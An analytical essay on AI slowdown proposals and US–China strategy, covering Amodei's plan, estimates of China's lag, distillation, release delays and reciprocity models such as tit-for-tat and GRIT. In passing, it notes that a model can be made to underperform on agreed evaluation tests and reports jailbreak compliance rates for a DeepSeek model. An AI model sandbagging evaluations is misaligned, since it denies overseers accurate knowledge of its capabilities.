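3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to admitting embedded evaluators. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any commitment about the pace of development. But they would mainly reassure Americans. Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator is METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, and the Chinese government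 would have little reason to trust its findings.

Amodei's plan also requires that any slowdown by companies be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, a passage Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If American companies slowed by more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and, Amodei expects, run the same risks the American companies were trying to prevent. If those projects avoided harm, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

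Amodei would lengthen the lead by ending sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by tightening security at AI companies. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wants a crackdown on chip smuggling and on unauthorised distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. He urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

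Under this limit, the total delay can be no longer than the lead. If the lead is seven months and American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies keep their current pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and runs out after 14 months. At three-quarters speed, it lasts 28 months. In both cases, American AI ends up seven months behind where it would have been at full speed, so a gentler slowdown spreads the same delay over a longer period.

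Seven months is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Unless China slows down as well, the United States can get that much time only by first lengthening its lead, which is why the controls are essential to his plan. But they also make the plan harder to carry out, because a government that wants the largest possible lead will be reluctant to give any of it up. Amodei's rule limits how much of the lead companies may give up but doesn't require them to give up any.

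### What the plan offers China

Amodei's plan invites China to talk but attaches few terms. His summary of global coordination includes no date, no limit that both countries would observe, and no action China could take to trigger a deeper American slowdown. Shultz describes a CBS interview in which the only agreement Amodei would accept as probably achievable was a treaty against using AI to produce biological weapons. Such a treaty would be useful, but it would not slow either country's general AI progress.

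The invitation is a standing offer in the sense that it is open from the beginning, since the steps can happen in any order and none of them requires the lead to be safe before talks begin. But Beijing can't accept it the way Moscow could have accepted the zero option, because it contains no specific bargain. American companies would slow down for their own safety, up to the limit, even if China refused to talk.

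Chinese restraint could still prolong the American slowdown. If China also worked at half speed, the lead would stop shrinking and American companies could keep to their slower pace for as long as they liked. An American government could make this an explicit promise to extend its own restraint by a month for each month of verified Chinese restraint. This would protect the United States against mistaken trust nearly as well as Amodei's version does, and it would give China a definite offer to respond to if it were willing to reciprocate.

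### How Anthropic arrived at the plan

Anthropic had come closer to a deferred offer four months earlier, in its May policy paper *2028* (2026). The paper compares a future in which democracies have a commanding lead with one in which China is competitive near the frontier. Anthropic wanted Washington to close loopholes in its chip controls and disrupt distillation, and thought these steps might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It supported safety talks with Chinese experts but argued that the talks would go best when the United States had a large advantage.

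Anthropic argues for a long lead partly on the grounds of safety at home. In a close race, it says, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also doubts that Chinese developers take enough care. It reports that only three of China's 13 top AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

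These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models and to start talks early, but they do little to support the claim that China will negotiate more readily if it is further behind. Wu's account of the Soviet record suggests the opposite. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends, because they would hold back its competitors.

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and chip controls were not enough, though for a time they had felt like all that was possible. The evidence of AI's power had since changed, above all because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. His geopolitical views stayed much the same, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he again called for a coalition of democracies.

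By then, Anthropic had also made a first promise to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. The sceptical Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls that the blog dismissed this promise in June as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The September plan avoids this problem by letting American companies slow down before China does. It shares its slogan with "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of leading AI companies.

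In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to let the government block dangerous models. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. It also chose to postpone the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

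The sequel makes the domestic half of the strategy much more specific but adds little to the half about China. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) notes that Amodei rarely mentions international coordination. It also quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### Replies from Washington, Beijing and the critics

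President Trump rejected the restraint. Alberto quotes him as saying that whoever wins AI wins. Trump and Amodei disagree less than it sounds, because both want to stop China from catching up. But Trump had applied only part of the pressure. NDTV reports that he had been open to selling China the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, and had not imposed sanctions on Chinese companies that had systematically distilled American models.

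Caution about retaliation may explain some of this. China can restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles and drones. Under a truce with the United States, China kept exporting the metals in return for lower tariffs, and Xi Jinping was about to visit Washington. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that American data centres also depend on many Chinese components. Chinese retaliation against tighter controls could therefore damage the industry that the controls are meant to keep ahead.

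The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, treated the plan as an attack. In the passage Alberto quotes, it called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global AI governance. The editorial is better evidence of how Beijing wants readers to see the plan than of what Chinese negotiators would accept in private. But the accusation had a basis in Amodei's essay, which also asked for tighter chip controls and the largest possible lead, so a Chinese official could easily read the talk of coordination as an afterthought.

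Several Western critics think Amodei undermined his own offer. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. He would rather start from what both countries stand to lose, as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks did during the Cold War, an example Amodei also mentions. Falcucci allows that the export controls may be sound and objects mainly to their prominence. Shultz goes further and accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. He points out that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that American companies have hardly been careful to prevent it.

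Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the idea of a lead too vague. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other had more AI in its factories and better robots. This is a problem for a plan that bases the permitted slowdown on the lead, since a lead of some months on general tests may be a poor measure of capability in drones or cyberattacks. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which raised the possibility that China would move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. A lead of 12 to 24 months would allow more time for safety but, on this argument, would also give China more reason to act.

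*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that the danger lies in slowing down, and that Trump's instinct was right. This criticism would be decisive against unconditional restraint, but it succeeds against Amodei's version only if companies overestimate their lead or struggle to speed up again once the lead is gone.

Amodei's plan also relies on a coalition of democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a closed group will struggle to achieve verification or legitimacy, even though a failure of control would harm both members and outsiders. At home, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected to the November proposals in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), complaining that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never mentions controlling the officials who could switch it off.

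### How far behind is China?

Whether the United States could follow the plan without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead and on how Chinese companies would respond to an American slowdown. In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that China was about six to seven months behind, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. The difference suggests that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, though many people assume they would carry on at the same speed and overtake.

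The lower figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a lag of six and a half months, based on how long ago American models reached the scores that the best Chinese models now get on dozens of tests.

The higher figure adds China's gains from fast following, the progress a trailing country makes by copying, learning from or training on the leader's work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Distillation is the most discussed form, but Chinese companies can also use efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work, or buy training data for less a few months after it first goes on sale.

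To estimate the benefit, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, whose calculation has three parts:

- The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, or compute, as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
- Past progress suggests that an advantage of this size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
- Evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments suggests that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months.

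Adding 6.5 months to Epoch's seven gives 13.5 months, in the middle of ChinaTalk's range. Subtracting 6.5 from the predicted 13 gives 6.5 months, close to the gap Epoch observes. This agreement is encouraging because Epoch's estimate is based on model performance and the Institute for Progress's on computing power. But the evidence on distillation is scarce, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and other estimates of its value vary widely.

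ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down further than many people think without losing its lead, and so might not need an agreement with China in order to regulate. This could help a hedged strategy, because Washington could take opening steps of restraint without giving up much of its lead and see how Beijing responds. But Washington would also have less need of a deal, which could make it less willing to offer one.

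### Limits on research inputs

One way to slow down is to restrict the inputs to AI progress, such as companies' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute sets companies back less than one might expect.

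The same figures give a rough estimate of how much less. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it produces a 13-month lead, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table applies this to cuts in American compute. In one column, fast following still recovers 6.5 months. In the other, it recovers half of whatever lead there is, which may be more realistic because a smaller lead leaves less to copy.

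| American compute | Advantage over China | Lead without fast following | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

On these assumptions, the United States could halve its companies' compute and stay ahead, but a cut to a quarter might use up the whole lead. The result depends on the starting advantage, which other sources estimate to be smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* makes a similar argument from an earlier estimate of ten to one for the two countries as a whole. At the same rate per doubling, that ratio would give a lead of about 11 months before accounting for copying.

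The calculation also relies on the past relationship between compute and progress, which recursive self-improvement could change. Anthropic argues that as AI does more of the research, an advantage in compute will lead to better methods, which will make the lead more durable. If American companies restricted automated research and Chinese ones did not, this effect would start to favor China. A limit that sets American companies back three months today might set them back further in a year.

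Amodei's proposed measures so far are much smaller. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled a 60- to 90-day waiting period for every model improvement, starting in January 2027. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to five months, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The postponed training run would gain only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat understates the gain.

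A lead of six or seven months could absorb any of these delays, even if China did not slow down at all. Lifland objects that the delays are far too short. He thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, and no plausible lead is that long. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume their research, but move only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

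The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is partly about how quickly researchers can learn to align powerful systems. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a great difference, a long lead might provide most of that time, and a deal with China would be a useful addition. If Lifland is right, there is no safe way to proceed without a deal.

### Holding back new models

American companies could instead keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each new model. ChinaTalk considers an extra six-month delay, assuming that fast following is worth about six months to China. Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries might not change much.

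Suppose that an American company finishes a model in January, and that Chinese companies normally match a new American model seven months after its release. The outcome of a delay depends on how much they rely on having the model to study:

| | Release | China matches it | Gap since completion | Gap since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | January | August | 7 months | 7 months |
| Six-month delay, China loses six months | July | February of the next year | 13 months | 7 months |
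| Six-month delay, China loses nothing | July | August | 7 months | 1 month |

The truth probably lies between the two delayed cases. The gap between the countries' best systems does not shrink in either case, and it grows if China depends heavily on copying. ChinaTalk likewise expects delayed releases to sustain this gap and perhaps widen it. But the gap between the models that customers can buy may shrink. In the last row, an American model would have the market to itself for just one month, which could create political pressure to end the delay even though the real lead was intact.

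ChinaTalk notes that delaying a model's public release doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because companies still use their most capable models internally. Delays give developers time to test a model before the public can misuse it, but they would not by themselves stop recursive self-improvement or an accident like the one at OpenAI. Amodei's waiting period is aimed more directly at those dangers, because it restricts what a company may do with its own new model.

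Beijing might also see a delay as another export control, because it protects the American lead partly by giving Chinese developers less to copy. Washington could offer to shorten the delays in exchange for Chinese limits, but that would leave less time for testing.

### Secrecy, theft and chips

All these calculations depend on the size of the American lead, which nobody can measure precisely. Epoch dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best systems to themselves for months, while ChinaTalk sees evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that the true lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest. A secret Chinese project would make the true lead shorter than it appears. If Washington believed it was nine months ahead when it was really six, and slowed down by nine, it would end up three months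 behind.

Theft could close the gap much more suddenly than distillation. A spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, would have the finished system. Unreleased models are especially attractive targets, and longer delays would leave more of them on company servers. Amodei's emphasis on security therefore makes sense even to someone who doubts the rest of his strategy.

American companies have started to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. If these results last, the lead could grow towards 13 months without further chip controls.

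ChinaTalk doubts that the problem is solved. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' exchanges as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also does little to protect its coding ability, because users can still see the actions it takes and check whether the code works. In February Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese distillation, including around 13 million from a campaign by the company MiniMax focused on coding by agents. Coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so copying may have helped China most in the area where a slowdown is most needed.

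Chinese chip production is a slower threat. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, China would gain that much by doubling its compute while America's stayed the same. Anthropic cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei, China's main rival to Nvidia, will produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. On those figures, the American advantage is growing. But NDTV describes Beijing's ability to rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres as a harder loophole to close. A slowdown lasting several years would also give China's chip industry more time to improve.

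### Who would pay for going first

Slowing down also costs companies money. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose sales, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. The Chinese industry is still far from able to replace them. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and in October Amodei wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, which reports the remark, also found a warning in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the postponed training run made headlines. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors approved,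 but they evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss.

Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since only the company knew the original date and decides when to resume. If American readers can't check, Chinese officials can't either, so the delay does little to reassure them. Embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, but Beijing would still need a reason to believe the evaluators.

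Each American company's nearest competitors are the other American companies. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", as Freedom Bunker reports, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to wait. If Anthropic slows down and Google does not, the United States loses none of its lead over China but gains little safety. How much safety the country gains, and how much of its lead it loses, depends mostly on whether the other leading companies slow down too. Amodei's plan requires the government's help for that, which the president has refused to give.

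## Answering restraint with restraint: tit-for-tat pacing

Amodei would let American companies slow down without waiting for China, but he did not specify what Beijing should do in return. *Before parity*, published by China Books Review in the spring of 2026, suggested a rule that would apply to whichever country was ahead. At the time, President Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping, and Anthropic had let a few selected institutions use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their software. *Before parity* assumed that China would eventually catch up, and called for Washington to use the summit to agree on some principles while it still had an advantage.

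Under the main principle, a model that passed a clearly defined threshold above the state of the art would trigger a "defensive catch-up period", in which its maker's country would hold back while defenders prepared. With Mythos, banks and software companies would get time to repair flaws before attackers could find them. Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model moved ahead. In exchange for Chinese restraint, Washington could also let Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to check the code of some important Chinese firms, with strict limits on how much they ran the model.

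The author does not say who would declare that a model had passed the threshold. The model's developer would know first but would lose sales by admitting it, and the developer's government might want to use the model. The best arrangement is probably for the two countries to agree on the tests and passing scores beforehand. Each country's evaluators could then announce results that the other country's experts would understand, though a developer could still hide a model or make it underperform on the tests.

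The author also doesn't define defection. For the leader, an obvious case would be releasing the model early or using it for cyberattacks during the catch-up period. Training its successor would presumably be allowed, since the principle is meant to give defenders time. The trailing country has no such model to hold back, so it would instead defect by stealing the leader's model or attacking systems that defenders had not yet repaired. The author partly addresses this problem by proposing that deeper American engagement depend on measurable changes in China's conduct in cyberspace.

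The proposal also lacks a response to a breach. A proportionate one would be to shorten the next catch-up period by however long the other side had cheated, or to suspend the code checks for Chinese firms. Even with these gaps filled, the exchange would be lopsided, because only the United States would have to observe catch-up periods if it stayed ahead.

### Tit-for-tat and its mistakes

Game theorists study such exchanges with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores higher in a single round whatever the other player does, but over many rounds each player can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

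In the early 1980s Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated games. The winner, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It also won a second tournament of 63 programs, although all the entrants had seen the results of the first. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated at once, forgave opponents that resumed cooperating, and was easy to understand.

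Tit-for-tat is not the best strategy in every setting. In the closest repeat of Axelrod's tournament, about twenty years later, it came fourteenth out of 50. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* adds that the payoffs matter a great deal. When two earlier researchers had people play seven versions of the game, cooperation ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 percent.

A bigger weakness for governments is that one mistake can set off repeated retaliation. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, while the first returns to cooperating, and they then take turns defecting. Another accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting every round. In the long run the pair spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, so each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points instead of 3, the same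 as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Rarer accidents delay this decline but don't prevent it.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that a player can repair most of the damage by sometimes forgiving a defection, and can do so without inviting exploitation. Let *g* be the probability that this "generous" tit-for-tat cooperates after its opponent has defected. Two kinds of cheating limit how high *g* can go:

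- An opponent who defects in every round gets 5 points when forgiven and 1 when not, an average of 1 + 4*g*. This is no better than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as *g* is at most 1/2.
- An opponent who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points at first. In the next round it meets retaliation with probability 1 − *g* and gets nothing instead of 3, an expected loss of 3(1 − *g*). Cheating does not pay if that loss is at least 2, so *g* can be at most 1/3.

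The second limit is stricter, so a player can forgive one defection in three. (The encyclopedia prints 25 percent, but its formula gives one third.) With this much forgiveness, an accidental defection leads to an average of two retaliatory moves before cooperation resumes. The table gives the long-run average when each player's intended move goes wrong with the probability shown.

| Chance of error | Strict tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat |
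|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25 | 2.97 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 2.86 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 2.25 | 2.56 |

A player can also show contrition, which means accepting retaliation for its own mistake without hitting back. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity is highly effective against players who have not adapted to errors, and that contrition does better against those who have. But a player can show contrition only if it knows it was at fault. *Don't Look Back in Anger* considers rivals who each believe the other wronged them first, so both expect an apology and neither offers one. Washington and Beijing could easily end up in this position, since Washington can point to years of Chinese hacking and Beijing to American chip controls.

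### Arms races without negotiations

Two governments can take turns showing restraint without signing anything. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, say that a state bargains tacitly when it tries to change another state's policy through its own behaviour instead of through diplomacy. For example, a state at war might refrain from bombing civilian targets, hoping that its enemy will do the same.

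Downs and Rocke simulated an arms race in which one state makes a cooperative gesture without knowing what kind of rival it faces. A reciprocal rival matches the state's last change in armaments, a deadlocked rival keeps building at the same rate whatever the state does, and a cautious rival answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one.

How long a gesture lasts matters when dealing with the cautious rival. Suppose both states have been adding 10 missiles a year and one cuts its additions to 6. Under Downs and Rocke's rule, the cautious rival closes half the gap each year. It first cuts to 8 and then, if the first state stays at 6, to 7 and 6.5. If the first state instead takes the 8 as a rebuff and returns to 10, it loses the chance to cooperate with a rival that was willing.

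Misperception makes such a reply even harder to recognise. If the rival sees only half of the original cut of 4, it thinks the first state is now adding 8 and reduces its own additions to 9. The first state, seeing only half of that reduction, may not notice any change. Downs and Rocke included a similar bias in their simulation. They comment that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible and that assuming a smaller one would be historically naive.

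*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that, in a model of a repeated security dilemma, public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation and private ones lead to conflict. An intuitive reason is that a state can understand its rival's retaliation if it knows the rival has misread it. Otherwise, the retaliation looks like an unprovoked attack. Governments that want to exchange restraint therefore have a reason to tell each other what they think they have seen.

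### Osgood's GRIT

Tit-for-tat begins with a cooperative move and assumes the other player will notice it. The American psychologist Charles Osgood was more concerned with rivals who already distrusted each other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that the United States try "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. Washington would declare that it meant to reduce tension, then announce a series of small concessions and carry out each one on schedule. It would invite Moscow to respond but would take the first few steps whether or not Moscow did.

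The concessions had to be easy to check and too small to endanger the United States, which would keep its nuclear deterrent and strong conventional forces throughout. If Moscow reciprocated, Washington would make larger concessions. If Moscow took advantage, Washington would respond just firmly enough to restore the previous balance, and then continue the programme. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an analysis of such strategies, likewise warns against steps too large for the other side to match.

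GRIT is therefore a kind of hedged strategy. Unlike strict tit-for-tat, it continues making concessions for a while without an answer, which gives a suspicious rival time to decide that the offer is real. But it also lets a rival set on exploitation take several concessions instead of one.

Svenn Lindskold, another psychologist, reviewed the laboratory evidence for GRIT in 1978. In a typical study, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent they believed was another person, but whose moves the experimenters had fixed. This let the experimenters test parts of GRIT separately, for instance by having the opponent announce a cooperative move before making it. Lindskold found that such announcements encouraged cooperation, that repeated conciliatory acts built trust, and that keeping equal power protected the conciliator from exploitation. In an experiment he published with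 a colleague that year, GRIT produced more cooperation than tit-for-tat from both individuals and groups.

In experiments reported in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that errors reduced cooperation when a partner played strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect.

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* compares extortionate computer opponents, which claim the larger share of the gains from cooperation, with generous ones, which leave the larger share to the human player. Each type faced 30 people. The players cooperated 67.7 percent of the time with generous opponents but only 34.2 percent with extortionate ones, though both types gave similar incentives to cooperate. The gap widened over time, as cooperation with generous opponents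 rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten, while cooperation with extortionate ones rose only from 30.3 to 39.7 percent. The generous programs also earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones.

A government that offers mutual restraint while trying to maximize its own lead somewhat resembles the extortionate programs. But these experiments are weak evidence about governments, because the players had small sums at stake, answered to nobody, and could see each of the other side's moves immediately.

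### Kennedy's initiative of 1963

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed it and announced that his country would stop producing strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all but underground nuclear tests. According to Russia Matters, both superpowers later announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material, along with modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe, without negotiating the details.

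The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these events "the Kennedy experiment" and treated them as a real-world trial of ideas like Osgood's. In his account, the exchange slowed in the autumn partly because it had worked too well. Public hopes were high, West Germany objected to further steps, and Kennedy's administration was looking ahead to an election. Others have since treated the speech as a model. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) recommended that President Obama approach Iran the same way, by taking a substantial first step and promising more if Iran responded.

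However, the case is a seriously flawed test of GRIT. Goodby dates the negotiation of the treaty to 1961–63, so the talks were well under way before Kennedy spoke. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that Khrushchev had already agreed to high-level talks in Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis, only eight months earlier, had given both leaders another reason to reduce tension. Both countries also gave up little, since they had finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could go on testing underground. The speech may have sped up an agreement that both sides already wanted, but one case with so many other causes cannot show that it would have persuaded an unwilling rival.

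CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts an earlier halt that broke down. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did too. The halt began seven months later, after both sides had hurried through many more tests. It lasted nearly three years, but the negotiators could not agree on how to verify a permanent ban, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The 1963 treaty avoided much of the dispute over verification by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. Each side could check for the other kinds of test with its own instruments.

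A rival does not always reciprocate a concession, even one that is visible and requires sacrifice. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, but the United States did not follow, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in early 1987.

### Telling restraint from weakness

A pause in AI training is harder to observe than a pause in atmospheric nuclear testing. One reason is that China has models it does not make public, according to a security specialist in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) lists imperfect intelligence and deliberate misrepresentation among the obstacles to ending arms races, and both apply here.

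The delay in seeing a rival's progress also limits how quickly either side can respond. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin suggested that the United States temporarily withdraw half its nuclear forces, give the Soviet Union six weeks to do the same, and make the cut permanent if it did. His plan, which Downs and Rocke cite as an example of an arms-control initiative, included heaping earth over missile silos, a step Soviet satellites could have seen. If an American AI company paused for six weeks, Chinese analysts might need longer than that just to confirm it.

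Decisions made before a pause can also look like defections from it. If both countries began a pause in March and a Chinese company released a model in May that it had finished training in February, American officials might think China had cheated. Under a strict tit-for-tat policy, the United States would then end the pause even though China had not broken its promise.

The opposite mistake is to see restraint where there is none. Chinese companies might train fewer large models because they lack chips, or continue training in secret. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is willing to reciprocate, and that a willing China would appear to slow down 90 percent of the time. If an unwilling China would also appear to slow down 60 percent of the time, because of shortages or concealment, a visible slowdown raises the chance that China is willing only to 60 percent.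 If an unwilling China would appear to slow down only 10 percent of the time, a visible slowdown raises it to 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Washington learns less from a Chinese slowdown when export controls are more effective.

Fast following also makes Chinese restraint harder to recognize, because an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers even if Beijing had not chosen to hold back. Washington might mistake this for reciprocity, offer further restraint, and then feel betrayed when Chinese companies found another source of progress.

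### Unequal sacrifices and a short game

The two countries would give up different things by pausing for the same length of time. Chan (2026) testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for AGI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes the United States as ahead in large, sophisticated models and China as ahead in AI for robots and other physical systems. In a three-month pause at the frontier, the United States could therefore lose part of the lead it values most, while China continued the work it cares about more.

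If Chan is right, such a pause would be easier for Beijing to accept, and Washington should infer less from its acceptance. An equal exchange might have to involve different kinds of restraint. For example, the United States could delay using a dangerous new model while China stopped certain cyber operations. The two governments would find it hard to avoid disputes over whether these concessions were equal.

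Reciprocity also depends on future rounds. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) explains that the threat of retaliation deters cheating only if states care enough about the future and expect to keep dealing with each other. Many American warnings about AI imply a short time horizon. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the time to set the conditions of the competition was limited. In June, Politico's *‘It’s a hurricane warning’* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) reported that the United States had at most six to 12 months before Beijing could compete with its newest models.

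Suppose each round lasts three months and has a one-in-three chance of being the last that matters. The game then lasts three rounds, or nine months, on average. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a side that cheats gains 2 points. Under strict tit-for-tat, it has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 points in the next round, so its expected loss is also 2. Strict retaliation therefore only just deters cheating, and any forgiveness would make cheating worthwhile. If the expected game were shorter, even strict retaliation would fail. A publicly known final date would be worse still, because both sides would have a reason to defect in the last round and, anticipating that, in the round before.

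Smaller steps can help. Jervis (1978) argues that cooperation is more likely when states have little to gain from exploiting others and little to lose from being exploited. If a smaller concession cuts the reward for cheating from 5 points to 4 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, a player in the same short game can forgive half of its opponent's defections. But small steps provide less safety, and a short game leaves little time to build up to larger ones.

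### Which designs cope best

Both sides should choose a form of restraint that outsiders can see. A model's release date is public, but the date its training ended usually is not. The catch-up period is fairly easy to check, because an early public release would be obvious. Secret use of a model in a cyberattack would be much harder to spot, and checking limits on training would require inspection methods that do not rely on company announcements.

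Each step should last long enough for the other side to notice and answer it. An opening offer of six months, with smaller commitments inside it, would be more useful than a six-week pause that ended before Beijing had verified it. The United States would lose more from a longer offer if China exploited it, so the offer's length should depend on how confident Washington is about its lead. The two governments could also exchange lists of the models already trained when a pause began, so that neither mistook the later release of one for a defection.

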